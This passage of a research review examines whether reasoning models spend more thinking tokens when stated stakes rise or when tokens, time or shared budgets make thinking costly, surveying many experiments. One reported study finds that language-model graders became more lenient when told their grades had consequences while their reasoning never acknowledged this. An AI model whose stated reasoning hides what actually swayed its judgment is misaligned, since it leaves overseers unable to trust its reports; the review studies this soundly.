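In an earlier experiment, Kassenaar and colleagues trained a model with a short and a long mode on Countdown, a number puzzle, using problems that were about equally hard. The model ended up using only one mode because it gained nothing by telling the problems apart. Likewise, a model gains nothing by learning to tell prices apart if it trains with only one price.

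Varying the price during training is not enough if the network can't observe it. Suppose the price C changes at random from problem to problem. With p(t) as the chance of a correct answer after t tokens and V as its value, the average payoff from thinking for t tokens is

V·p(t) − E[C]·t

When the price is hidden from the model, the best policy is the same as if the price were always at its average, so it is again a fixed one. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes AnytimeReasoner, a method that trains a model under randomly drawn token budgets. Such training could teach the model to adjust to a particular budget only if it had some information about that budget while thinking.

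A large language model might respond to a change in the penalty for thinking even if that penalty was fixed during training. Unlike Hamrick and colleagues' manager, it can read about the penalty in its prompt, and ordinary text contains many examples of people taking more care when more is at stake. Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty gives the model no additional reward for using this knowledge, but doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge.

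### Switching strategies without a price

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that models learn to use thinking efficiently even when the reward doesn't penalize longer thinking. They call the best use of limited thinking "resource rationality" and tested for it with a puzzle they named the variable attribution task. A model sees several variables and the results of several trials, and has to find the two variables that determine the result. The prompt gives the logical rule that connects those two variables to the result, for example that the result is 1 only when both variables are 1.

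A model can solve the puzzle by checking each possible pair against all the trials, or by going through the trials and eliminating pairs that don't fit. Elimination can narrow down the possibilities quickly, but the model has to keep track of many at once, whereas checking pairs requires remembering only one at a time. The researchers generated 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables, gave them to two reasoning models and two ordinary models, and used another language model to classify the strategies in the responses. On a test set of 100 responses, its classifications matched human labels 86% of the time.

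The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables, and switched towards elimination as the number of variables grew. They switched less when the rule was XOR (the result is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1) or its opposite, XNOR. The Qwen models hardly used elimination for these rules. Hu, Roshan and Varma argue that elimination is less worthwhile under XOR because each trial rules out fewer possibilities.

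The arithmetic doesn't clearly support that explanation. If zeros and ones are equally common and the variables are independent, a trial rules out half of the wrong pairs on average under XOR, but at most three-eighths under the "both are 1" rule. XOR is harder because a solver can't cross out any single variable and has to keep a list of pairs. Under the "both are 1" rule, a solver can cross out every variable that was 0 when the result is 1. The models may have used elimination where it was easy to write down.

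A rule based on a visible cue could also account for much of the switching. A statistical model using only the number of possible pairs had a pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, of 0.147. Adding the number of trials and the interaction between the two raised it only to 0.160. The number of pairs follows from the number of variables in the prompt, so a language model could learn to list pairs when there are few variables and eliminate them when there are many.

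The experiment shows that models can change strategy depending on a problem's structure without training that penalizes token use. It provides much less evidence that they compare benefits with costs, because Hu, Roshan and Varma varied neither the value of a correct answer nor the cost of thinking. The ordinary models switched strategies too, so the switch doesn't depend on training as a reasoning model. The researchers acknowledge that longer traces might come from limits on how well a model's attention tracks information. A model with that limitation would need to write more as the number of variables grew, regardless of the value of a correct answer.

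## What happens when the stated stakes rise

A researcher can raise the stated stakes by changing one sentence in the prompt while keeping the question the same. A model that weighs whether more thinking is worth the extra tokens should then write a longer reasoning trace. If the model instead stops at a confidence threshold or follows a trade-off learned in training, the length should not change. Few if any published studies count reasoning tokens on identical questions at low and high stakes. Most record whether the answers improve, how long the final answers are, or which options the model chooses, so they test the prediction only indirectly.

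### Fifty cents for a correct answer

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work for pay, such as adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving a small sudoku. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts, one of which was a neutral control. Two other prompts promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and the remaining two ruled out any payment. In each pair, one prompt also told the model that it was a human participant.

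Promising a bonus made little difference to accuracy. Without the human role, accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt ruled out payment and 68.6% when it promised the bonus. With the human role, it was 68.6% in both cases. Each prompt produced 3,680 answers, so the bonus is unlikely to raise average accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

However, the tasks left little room for a gain. Under the control prompt, the models averaged between 90% and 100% on four of the eight tasks, and perfect scores on those four would have raised the overall average by only 2.3 points. On three others, they averaged just 25.0% (sudoku), 27.2% (counting zeros) and 37.0% (copying strings of symbols). The models saw every task as an image, and Belotti and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to misread boards, poor counting and altered spaces. More thinking may not help a model that has misread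 the picture, so the gain curve on these tasks could be nearly flat.

The experiment also capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and counted any response that went over as wrong. Models with adjustable reasoning could spend at most 80% of that, or about 1,640 tokens, on thinking. If the promise of money had made a model think longer about a sudoku, the model could have exceeded the cap and been marked wrong on a puzzle it would otherwise have solved.

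Token counts would have been more informative than accuracy. The researchers collected them, but the paper and its appendix include them only for the control prompt. The researchers explain the null result by arguing that models have "no effort margin to adjust", because each query triggers a fixed computational process. Computation is roughly fixed for a single token, but the total varies because reasoning traces differ in length from one prompt to the next.

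Fifty cents is a small bonus, too. The students in Nairobi took about 40% longer only when a month's income was at stake.

### Praise for caution or for confidence

*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) measured reasoning length while changing the incentive. The experiment gave gpt-oss-20b the same calculations, such as converting numbers between bases and finding the day of the week for a date, under two prompts. One praised caution and rewarded the model for hedging when it was unsure. The other praised confident, concise answers. The model did 24 runs with each prompt at medium reasoning effort and another 24 at high.

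When the prompt praised caution, the model's hidden reasoning was about 546 characters longer at both high and medium effort, or roughly 140 tokens at four characters each. At high effort, the model got 19 of 24 answers right with the cautious prompt and 16 with the confident one. At medium effort, it got 15 right with both. It also hedged more often and made fewer confident mistakes with the cautious prompt.

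The two prompts differ in what they reward, not in how much, although this looks like a response to incentives. In the earlier example of a $10 answer, a step that raised the chance of being right from 60% to 65% was worth 50 cents. If an honest hedge already earns $7, the same step is worth nothing, because answering earns only $6 on average before the step and $6.50 after it. If a model weighs costs and benefits, praise for caution could therefore give it less reason to think.

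A simpler explanation is that the word "concise" asks for less text. The experiment had no neutral prompt, so nobody can tell whether praise for caution lengthened the reasoning or praise for concise answers shortened it. In another of the paper's tests, where nothing was at stake, the model wrote 1,100 to 1,300 more characters of reasoning when the prompt told it to show its steps for review than when the prompt asked for the briefest possible answer. There is also some doubt about what was measured, because the main text calls it hidden reasoning but the appendix defines it as the length of visible step-by-step text.

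### Promised rewards, threatened losses and hopeless tasks

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried a wider range of incentives by putting ten prefixes in front of more than 1,300 small tasks, including coding, summarising and creative writing. One prefix promised a $1,000 reward for success, and others threatened a punishment or a loss of money. Two were meant to discourage the model. One described the task as meaningless, and the other told the model it would probably fail and there was no point in trying hard.

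The threatened loss made responses longer in all five models, and the discouraging prefixes made them shorter and worse. The promise of money and the other encouraging prefixes had mixed effects across the models. None of the five was a reasoning model, so these token counts measure the length of the written answer. A longer essay or summary may show more effort or may just be wordier, and the language model that graded the work could have favoured longer answers.

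The model's different responses to gains and losses are hard to explain by weighing stakes alone. The stakes are the same whether success earns $1,000 or failure loses it, so a model that weighs them should respond equally to both, unless it counts losses more heavily than gains, as people tend to. A cue-based rule is a simpler explanation, since mentions of losing money might appear alongside careful work in the model's training text.

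The discouraging prefixes do not separate the explanations either. If effort makes no difference, the gain curve is flat, and a model that weighs the benefit of more thinking should stop early. But the prefix is also close to an instruction to stop trying, so a model trained to follow instructions may stop early for that reason instead.

### Whether a promise of money means anything

No model in these experiments received any money. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published economic experiments on models. Four consistently told the model about a hypothetical payment, two mentioned one for some tasks, and six did not mention one. They also quote a model that declined to take part, saying "I cannot participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment".

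Even a model that takes the promise of a bonus seriously may have other reasons to answer correctly. In *Artificial Effort*, the models did as well when the prompt ruled out payment as when it promised a bonus. If money had been the only reason to answer correctly, a model that weighs the benefit of thinking against its cost would not have thought at all when payment was ruled out. Training presumably gave correct answers some value already, and nobody knows how large that value is compared with 50 cents. If the bonus raised the total value of a correct answer by a tenth, the simple curve used earlier would predict only 95 more tokens than the baseline trace, 2,174 instead of 2,079, and an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point.

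Models at least respond to the size of a payoff. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, which averaged between $10 and $10 million. They varied the certain sum to find the amount at which each model was indifferent between the two options.

Four frontier models grew more cautious as the amounts rose. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the gamble at about $9 when it paid either $5 or $15, and at about $7.6 million when it paid either $5 million or $15 million. Its valuation therefore fell from about 10% below the average payoff to about 24% below. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% below the average to about 15% below, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8% below. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the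 average at all amounts. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the frontier models may be reproducing a human pattern in their training data, or that later training made them more careful when more is at stake.

In a second experiment, models gambled first for points with no use, and then for points that determined how many processor cores a model would receive, how strongly its later answers would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person would get. Eight of nine models changed their choices when the points had consequences, nearly always becoming more cautious.

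Payoff size has a less regular effect on bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a small share costs more when the sum is large, so the proposer can offer a smaller share with less risk of rejection. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only one of ten models steadily lowered its offers as the stakes rose.

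These experiments show that a sentence about payoffs can change what a model chooses, but the model could choose differently without thinking more. For example, it could learn to prefer the safe option whenever it sees a large number. Counting the reasoning tokens used for each gambling choice would test almost directly whether thinking effort tracks stakes, because the payoffs rise a millionfold while the gamble keeps the same form.

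### Outcomes that models prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured what each model preferred, so that the stakes didn't have to be money that means nothing to a model. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or enacting different policies, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The models chose consistently enough that the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out when building them.

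The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version with an outcome it ranked high at stake and another with one it ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two versions without being told which was which. In separate comparisons, the researchers kept the outcome fixed and either added an appeal stressing the competition's importance or varied other parts of the prompt.

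| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

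The percentages are how often the first version won, excluding ties, so 50% means no difference. A preferred outcome had no reliable effect for any model on any task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stakes. But the exhortation reliably improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. It also added an average of 17 words to essays, 14 to abstracts and 66 to incident reports, while the preferred outcome added fewer than five words to each.

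The models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, which shows that they processed the sentence about funding and could act on it. This complicates the idea that models ignore promised consequences. However, Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the worse work may be a milder form of a learned refusal.

The overall pattern fits a cue-based rule better than it fits weighing. A model that weighs stakes could infer from an exhortation that they are high, but it could infer the same from the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, which had no effect. However, a model's choice between two outcomes may not reflect anything it would work for, as Zhou and Ackerman conclude. The experiment also mainly measured the finished writing. When the researchers repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on, the preferred outcomes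 still did not improve the essays, but essay quality alone cannot show whether the models thought for longer.

### Words that change length by habit

If the preferred outcomes had lengthened the models' reasoning, the wording might still have been the cause, because small changes in text can greatly change trace length. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the 100 shortest responses in a sample, which averaged 263 tokens, with the 100 longest, which averaged 24,389. The shortest tended to begin with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Easy problems might lead to different openings, so the researchers made the models begin their reasoning with "To", and this alone switched them to a short, direct style.

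Surrounding text can have a similar effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote much shorter traces when the same problem came with a long input. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to wait and check everything again, both accuracy and trace length moved back towards their usual levels. So the models had stopped when more thinking would still have helped, even though the value of an answer and the price of a token were unchanged.

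Adding a sentence about stakes also makes the prompt longer and may change its tone. An experiment should therefore compare that sentence with an equally long one that mentions no consequences, or compare two sentences that differ only in the amount at stake. *Artificial Effort* came close to this by comparing a promise of payment with a statement that there would be no payment.

The tone of a prompt seems to affect accuracy less. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that adding emotional sentences before questions from six benchmarks rarely changed the accuracy of three models by much. High stakes may instead affect how an answer sounds. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) found that strengthening a model's internal signal for high stakes made its answers to everyday questions more hesitant.

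A model may also respond to stakes in ways unrelated to taking more care. In *Context Over Content* (2026), language models graded 1,520 fixed responses, and the researchers changed only one sentence about the consequences of the grades. The graders became more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences, but their reasoning did not acknowledge the sentence. Checking traces for mentions of the stakes therefore cannot reliably show whether the stakes had an effect.

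### When nothing is lost by thinking longer

None of these experiments penalized the use of reasoning tokens. Without a penalty, even a model that weighs the stakes against the tokens it uses has no reason to adjust its thinking to the stakes, so a null result is not evidence against such weighing. *Artificial Effort* also told the model in all five prompts, including those that ruled out payment, to solve each task as accurately as possible. A model that took this instruction at face value had the same aim in every condition and no stated reason to stop early.

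The writing experiment is more informative because urging the models to do well worked. It would have achieved little if the models had no reason to limit their effort and were already producing their best work. Something was holding them back, perhaps a learned aversion to using more words or a habitual length for each kind of document. If it was an aversion, and the models valued the promised outcome, they should have worked harder for it. They didn't, which leaves two main possibilities. Either the outcomes they preferred had no value to them as rewards, or habit determined how much they wrote. Promising a larger reward would not show which explanation is right, since a model could ignore 10,000 lives for either reason. Putting a price on tokens avoids part of the problem, because a token limit affects what a model can do whether or not it wants a reward.

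## What happens when thinking becomes more costly

A researcher can make a model's thinking more costly in three ways: cap the length of the reasoning trace, ask for less thinking through an instruction or effort setting, or let the model choose the length but penalize it for every token or second it uses. Papers often call each of these a budget, but only the penalty directly tests whether a model weighs the benefit of more thinking against its cost. A cap can shorten a trace without any choice by the model, and an instruction can shorten it because the model was trained to do what users ask.

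### A score that charges for tokens

Suppose a test awards 100 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, then deducts points for the reasoning tokens used. Assume the simple gain curve, with a 20% chance of guessing right and k = 0.001. If the test deducts one point per 200 tokens, a model that weighs accuracy against the deduction should stop at 2,773 tokens, where it would be right 95% of the time and score 81 on average. If the test deducts one point per 25 tokens, the model should stop at 693 tokens, where it would be right 60% of the time and score 32 on average. A model that still used 2,773 tokens would average −16, which is worse than the 20 it would average by guessing at once.

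Like the stakes, the price matters more on harder problems. With k = 0.0005, the best length is 4,159 tokens at the lower price and zero at the higher one. A model that shortened every trace by the same proportion would never give the harder problem more thinking than the easier one at the lower price and less at the higher price.

Published experiments that state a charge per token in the prompt are hard to find. Developers include such charges in training rewards, but the model usually can't see them. Most of the available evidence comes from experiments with caps, instructions, effort settings and deadlines.

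### Limits that models seldom reach

In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) gave models allowances of 1,024, 8,192 or 24,576 reasoning tokens on multiple-choice questions. Models with an allowance of 8,192 tokens used only 7% to 20% of it. Raising the allowance from 1,024 to 8,192 added 342 to 788 reasoning tokens per question and improved accuracy by 0.48 to 2.10 percentage points. Similarly, *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 reasoning tokens whether its allowance was 1,000 or 20,000.

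A cap far above a model's usual length does not constrain the model, so these results are not evidence that models ignore cost. But a model that weighed costs and benefits perfectly would have stopped so early only if more thinking had a cost or no longer helped. Either more thinking had stopped helping these models, or they had learned in training to treat thinking as costly or to keep to a customary length.

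Whether the larger allowance was worthwhile depends on the price of tokens. If a correct answer is worth a dollar, the added accuracy was worth 0.5 to 2.1 cents. The added tokens would cost 0.3 to 0.8 cents at $10 per million and 3.4 to 7.9 cents at $100 per million.

### Announcing a token limit

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told Qwen3-14B its token budget and asked it to be concise. The model answered 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. The prompt typically shortened its reasoning traces by 12% to 17%.

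The size of the limit had little effect on trace length. As the stated limit rose from 512 tokens to 16,384, the median trace on GPQA Diamond went from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. On both benchmarks, each doubling of the limit lengthened traces by only about 1%. Only 1.9% of GPQA Diamond traces stayed within the 512-token limit. A model that treated the limit as real and planned around it would have written much less at 512 tokens and changed little, if at all, at 16,384. The result looks more like a cue-based rule, in which any mention of a limit makes the model write somewhat less. But no penalty was stated for exceeding the limit, so a model that weighs costs against benefits could also have ignored the number.

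Carlon and colleagues also tested whether the shorter traces were more efficient. They cut off traces written with and without the prompt at the same point and compared the answers available at that point. The differences were small and mixed, from −0.5 to +1.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and from −0.9 to +2.0 on MMLU-Pro. An instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer worked better. It shortened the median MMLU-Pro trace from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens, any gain was too small to be sure of. Qwen3-14B can shorten its reasoning substantially when asked, even though it responds weakly to a number.

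*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that other models vary in how they respond to requests to hurry that arrive partway through a trace. Qwen and gpt-oss models generally wrote less, while Magistral barely changed. If the request came when a trace was about 90% complete, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it. Models that had to stop reasoning sometimes continued reasoning in the answer, so counting only the tokens in the trace can overstate how much the reasoning was reduced.

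### Effort settings in current models

An effort setting can indicate how heavily a model's tokens are penalised if training links the two. Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that developers can put an effort label in the prompt during reinforcement learning and penalise length more heavily when the label is low. Thinking Machines did this with its model Inkling, which receives an effort level between 0 and 1. In training, each level had its own penalty per token. Unlike a model trained with a single unstated penalty, Inkling therefore received information about the penalty in its input. It could have learned to take that penalty into account, or it could have learned a separate habit for each range of levels.

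The simple curve suggests a way to tell these apart. Halving the price per token raises the best length by 25% on a fairly easy problem (k = 0.002) and by 50% on a harder one (k = 0.0005). Lower prices should therefore lengthen traces proportionally more on harder problems. The price would have to fall to a sixteenth of its original level to double the best length on the easier problem.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared effort settings in eight recent models on mathematics, science and two sets of software-agent tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier than a budget the model fits to the task.

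This is evidence against precise weighing of costs, but weaker evidence than the multiples suggest. A model cannot verify with certainty that it has solved a task, and an agent's bill includes rereading its history at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made 28.4 calls per task at the higher setting and 14.7 at the lower one, and input charges made up nearly half of the final bill. Higher settings also led agents to check their work more. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both settings, its average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

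Turning reasoning off did not always save money. On command-line tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, the model averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning as at low effort. An experiment on agents therefore has to measure the total cost of each task, because a model can think less in each step but take more steps.

Accuracy gains usually shrink at the highest effort settings. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison report in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) that moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1.3 on HLE, a very hard set of expert questions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed, but each task ran only once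 per setting, so chance could explain the drop.

Hu and Wang saw little effect of gpt-oss's effort setting on arithmetic, but Carlon and colleagues found that on harder questions it strongly affected when the model finished. Completed low- and medium-effort traces gave answers 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than high-effort traces cut at the same length. Most of the early advantage came from finishing sooner. When neither trace had finished, the differences in accuracy were smaller and mixed.

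Sun and colleagues also asked models to choose their own effort level from a task's description. The models' choices were not consistently better than random assignment. Models might still adjust well once they start working, but they seem poor at estimating a gain curve in advance.

### Urgency, countdowns and deadlines

Limited time is a more natural reason to think less than lost points, and several experiments have put models under time pressure. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to questions for six models, two of them reasoning models. On average, responses were 10.6% shorter on common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter on grade-school mathematics and 5.5% shorter on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets.

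Wang, Bai and colleagues interpret the smaller cut on harder questions as a deliberate balance between speed and thoroughness. The simple curve predicts the opposite: making thinking more costly should shorten traces by a larger percentage on harder problems. The model could still be weighing costs against benefits, because an S-shaped curve could justify keeping a long argument intact. But the same pattern would appear if the model habitually trimmed introductions and explanations, which make up a smaller share of long responses.

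Their second experiment comes closer to telling the model what it gives up by thinking longer. In a game called BombRush, a model moves one square at a time across an eight-by-eight grid to find a bomb before it explodes. Reasoning uses up time at a fixed rate, such as five seconds for 500 tokens, and the model sees the remaining time before each move. Every token used on one move leaves less time for later moves.

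Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote less per move as time ran out, and QwQ-32B adjusted more. Their token use stayed stable without a countdown, so getting closer to the target does not explain the change. Qwen-2.5-72B was already brief and changed little. A version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 cut its reasoning sharply after the first move even without a countdown, and cut it more with one. QwQ-32B may be weighing the benefit of more thinking against the time it takes, or it may be following a rule of hurrying when a displayed number gets low. Changing how many seconds are deducted per token, while showing the same starting time, would test whether the model responds to the rate itself.

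Unlike a steady penalty on each second of thinking, a deadline doesn't reduce an answer's value until it passes, and then the answer is worth nothing. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) set time limits as multiples of a model's usual thinking time, gave the model a timer to consult and counted late answers as wrong. With three-quarters of its usual time, GPT-5.1 was late on 52% of GPQA Diamond questions. These questions have four options, so a random guess before the deadline would have had a 25% chance of being right.

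GPT-5.1 used the timer on only 8% of those questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 used it on every question but was still late on 57%. Ma and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to do better, and it finished 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions on time. But their reward for a correct answer rose with the share of the time limit used, which taught the model to fill the available time. A model that weighed the benefit of more thinking against the time it took would try to save time instead.

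*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested deadlines on simulated decisions about whether to accept a laboratory sample. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 worked under a prompt that allowed 60 seconds, and the researchers then calculated what its answers would have been worth under a 2.1-second deadline. The shorter deadline would have discarded the answers that were more valuable on average. Late answers would have gained an average of 0.25 over rejecting the sample, compared with 0.05 for answers that arrived on time, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1.

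In a later test on Haiku and Claude Opus 5.5, stating the real deadline changed the value delivered by at most 0.02. The models seem insensitive to time, but the test may have been too weak to detect a response. Its uncertainty extended to 0.048, while in the first experiment, switching every decision to Haiku's fast mode, which answers without thinking, would have gained only about 0.025. Measuring trace length under each stated deadline would test this more directly than measuring the value of the decisions.

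### Costs a model cannot perceive

The text a model works from doesn't show how many seconds have passed, what the provider charges or whether anyone is waiting, unless someone adds that information. A model might infer these things from context, but it cannot respond to a price change that leaves the text the same.

The missing cost, the user's waiting time, can be large. Sun and colleagues valued it at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, which comes to about $93 per million tokens at 100 tokens per second. For GPT-5.6 Terra on command-line tasks, waiting made up more than 80% of the estimated total cost at every setting they compared.

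Tokens are easier to perceive than seconds because they are part of the text, but most models track them poorly. *TASE* (2025) found that the vast majority of models lost precise control over token count even at moderate lengths, although a few of the best did much better. Models do connect length with time. When Wang, Bai and colleagues asked which of two responses had taken longer to generate, models answered correctly in 67% to 92% of cases without hints and 93% to 100% when they saw the token counts. Because the models were judging finished text, this doesn't show that a model can monitor its own trace.

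Counting tokens poorly matters more under a deadline than under a fixed price per token. To meet a deadline, a model has to track how much time is left. Under a fixed price, it can decide whether to take another step using only the price and rough estimates of the step's length and benefit, because it can't recover the tokens it has already used. A model that cannot count its own tokens could therefore still take a stated price into account.

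### Training against a clock

Singh's *Interoception* (2026), a Stanford course project, gave a model the information it lacked about elapsed and remaining time. Singh used Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. After each turn of up to 128 tokens, a simulator converted the model's tokens into seconds and added both times to the prompt. The time limits ranged from 1 to 40 seconds, but the model could exceed them.

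Before any training on the task, the model's answering time followed the time limit closely, with a correlation of 0.79, though the model solved only 15% of the puzzles. The prompt included an instruction to answer when time was nearly up, so the model may simply have been following it. The high correlation also doesn't quite fit a model that weighs whether more thinking is worthwhile. Countdown solutions are easy to check, so such a model should answer as soon as it finds one, however much time remains.

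Singh then trained the model with a reward for correct answers alone. Accuracy rose to 55%, but the correlation fell to −0.01 and the model left 42% of the puzzles unanswered. The reward did not penalize taking longer, so training did not teach the model to keep to the limit. The model still had access to the clock, which means that a model needs information about a constraint to take it into account, but the information alone is not enough.

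Other versions added a bonus for answering on time to the 1 point for a correct answer. Any answer within the limit earned the full bonus, which shrank the further past the limit an answer came. With a bonus of 0.15, the model reached 50% accuracy, but its answering time did not follow the limit. With a bonus of 0.30, its answering time followed the limit with a correlation of 0.90, but accuracy was only 17%.

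The rewards suggest that this isn't a response to the larger bonus, although it looks like one. At the larger bonus, the punctual model could earn at most 0.17 + 0.30, or 0.47 per puzzle. The model trained with the smaller bonus would have earned at least 0.50 under the same rule, even if every answer came too late for any bonus. A model that weighed the rewards well would therefore have ignored the limit in both cases. The model trained with the larger bonus seems to have stayed stuck in its original habit of answering on time. Singh ran each setting only once, so chance may have decided each model's habit.

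## Dividing one thinking budget among several problems

When a model answers one question at a time, using extra tokens usually carries no penalty visible to the model. A shared budget sets one limit on reasoning tokens for several problems, so every token the model uses on one problem is unavailable for the others. Thinking longer about one problem therefore loses the points those tokens would have earned elsewhere, and both the gain and the loss can be measured in points.

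This also avoids a problem with prompts that state stakes for a single question, which is that nobody knows how much a promised dollar is worth to a model. Under a shared budget, only the relative values of the questions matter. Suppose each question i follows the simple gain curve, with its own value Vᵢ and rate kᵢ. The best division of the budget stops work on each question at

tᵢ = (1/kᵢ) ln[Vᵢ(1 − p₀)kᵢ / μ]

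or gives it no tokens if the logarithm is negative. This is the earlier stopping formula with μ in place of the price per token. Here μ is the value of the last token on every question that gets any, and it is whatever makes the times add up to the budget. If the points for every question double, μ doubles too, and the division stays the same. If the points for one question double, tokens should move to it from the others. A confidence threshold rule would move none.

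### A four-question exam

When each problem needs a fixed amount of thinking, choosing which ones to attempt is a knapsack problem, named after the task of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for four questions. The numbers shown here are the minimum it needs to solve each one.

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
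|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8,000 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 6 | 3,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4,000 | 1 |

The best set is questions 2, 3 and 4, which take 9,000 tokens and earn 15 points. A model can find this set by taking the questions in order of the last column, highest first, and skipping any that no longer fit the budget. If it works in the printed order, it uses 8,000 tokens on question 1, runs out partway through question 2 and scores 9. If it gives each question an equal 2,500 tokens, it solves only question 3 and scores 5.

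If question 1 is worth 18 points instead of 9, it brings 2.25 points per thousand tokens and moves ahead of question 2. The best set is now questions 1 and 3, worth 23 points together. The questions are as hard as before, so a policy that responds only to difficulty would keep its old choices and score 8 points less than the best set.

Choosing questions by points per token is a good but imperfect method. If question 1 were worth 11 points, the method would still choose questions 2, 3 and 4 for 15 points, although questions 1 and 3 would earn 16. Dividing the budget is also harder on a real exam, because the model has to estimate how many tokens each question will take and whether it can solve it.

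### Exams with up to 20 questions

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on exams of this kind. Five were open-weight models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were the Flash and Pro previews of DeepSeek-V4. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The prompt showed every question with its points, stated the total token budget and asked the model to maximize its score. The model could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. After its reasoning ended, it gave its answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards the budget.

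The researchers made 50 exams of each length and reused them with four scoring schemes and three question orders. Under the four schemes, every question was worth 10 points, each was worth a random 1 to 15 points, harder questions were worth more, or easier questions were worth more. The questions appeared in random order, easiest first, or hardest first. To measure effort, the researchers split each reasoning trace wherever the model named a question and counted the tokens in each segment as work on the question named at its start.

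| Correlation, averaged over seven models | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |

The figures for position and difficulty come from exams with equal points and random order, and each controls for the other. The figures for points come from exams with random points.

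The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared, which left less of the budget for later ones. As exams got longer, the models reached a smaller share of the questions. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams and 40% in the longest, where DeepSeek-V4 Flash did so on only 23%. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern when four of the models had to predict the output of short programs. In that test, the correlation between order of work and position was 0.99, and the correlation between effort and points was about 0.02.

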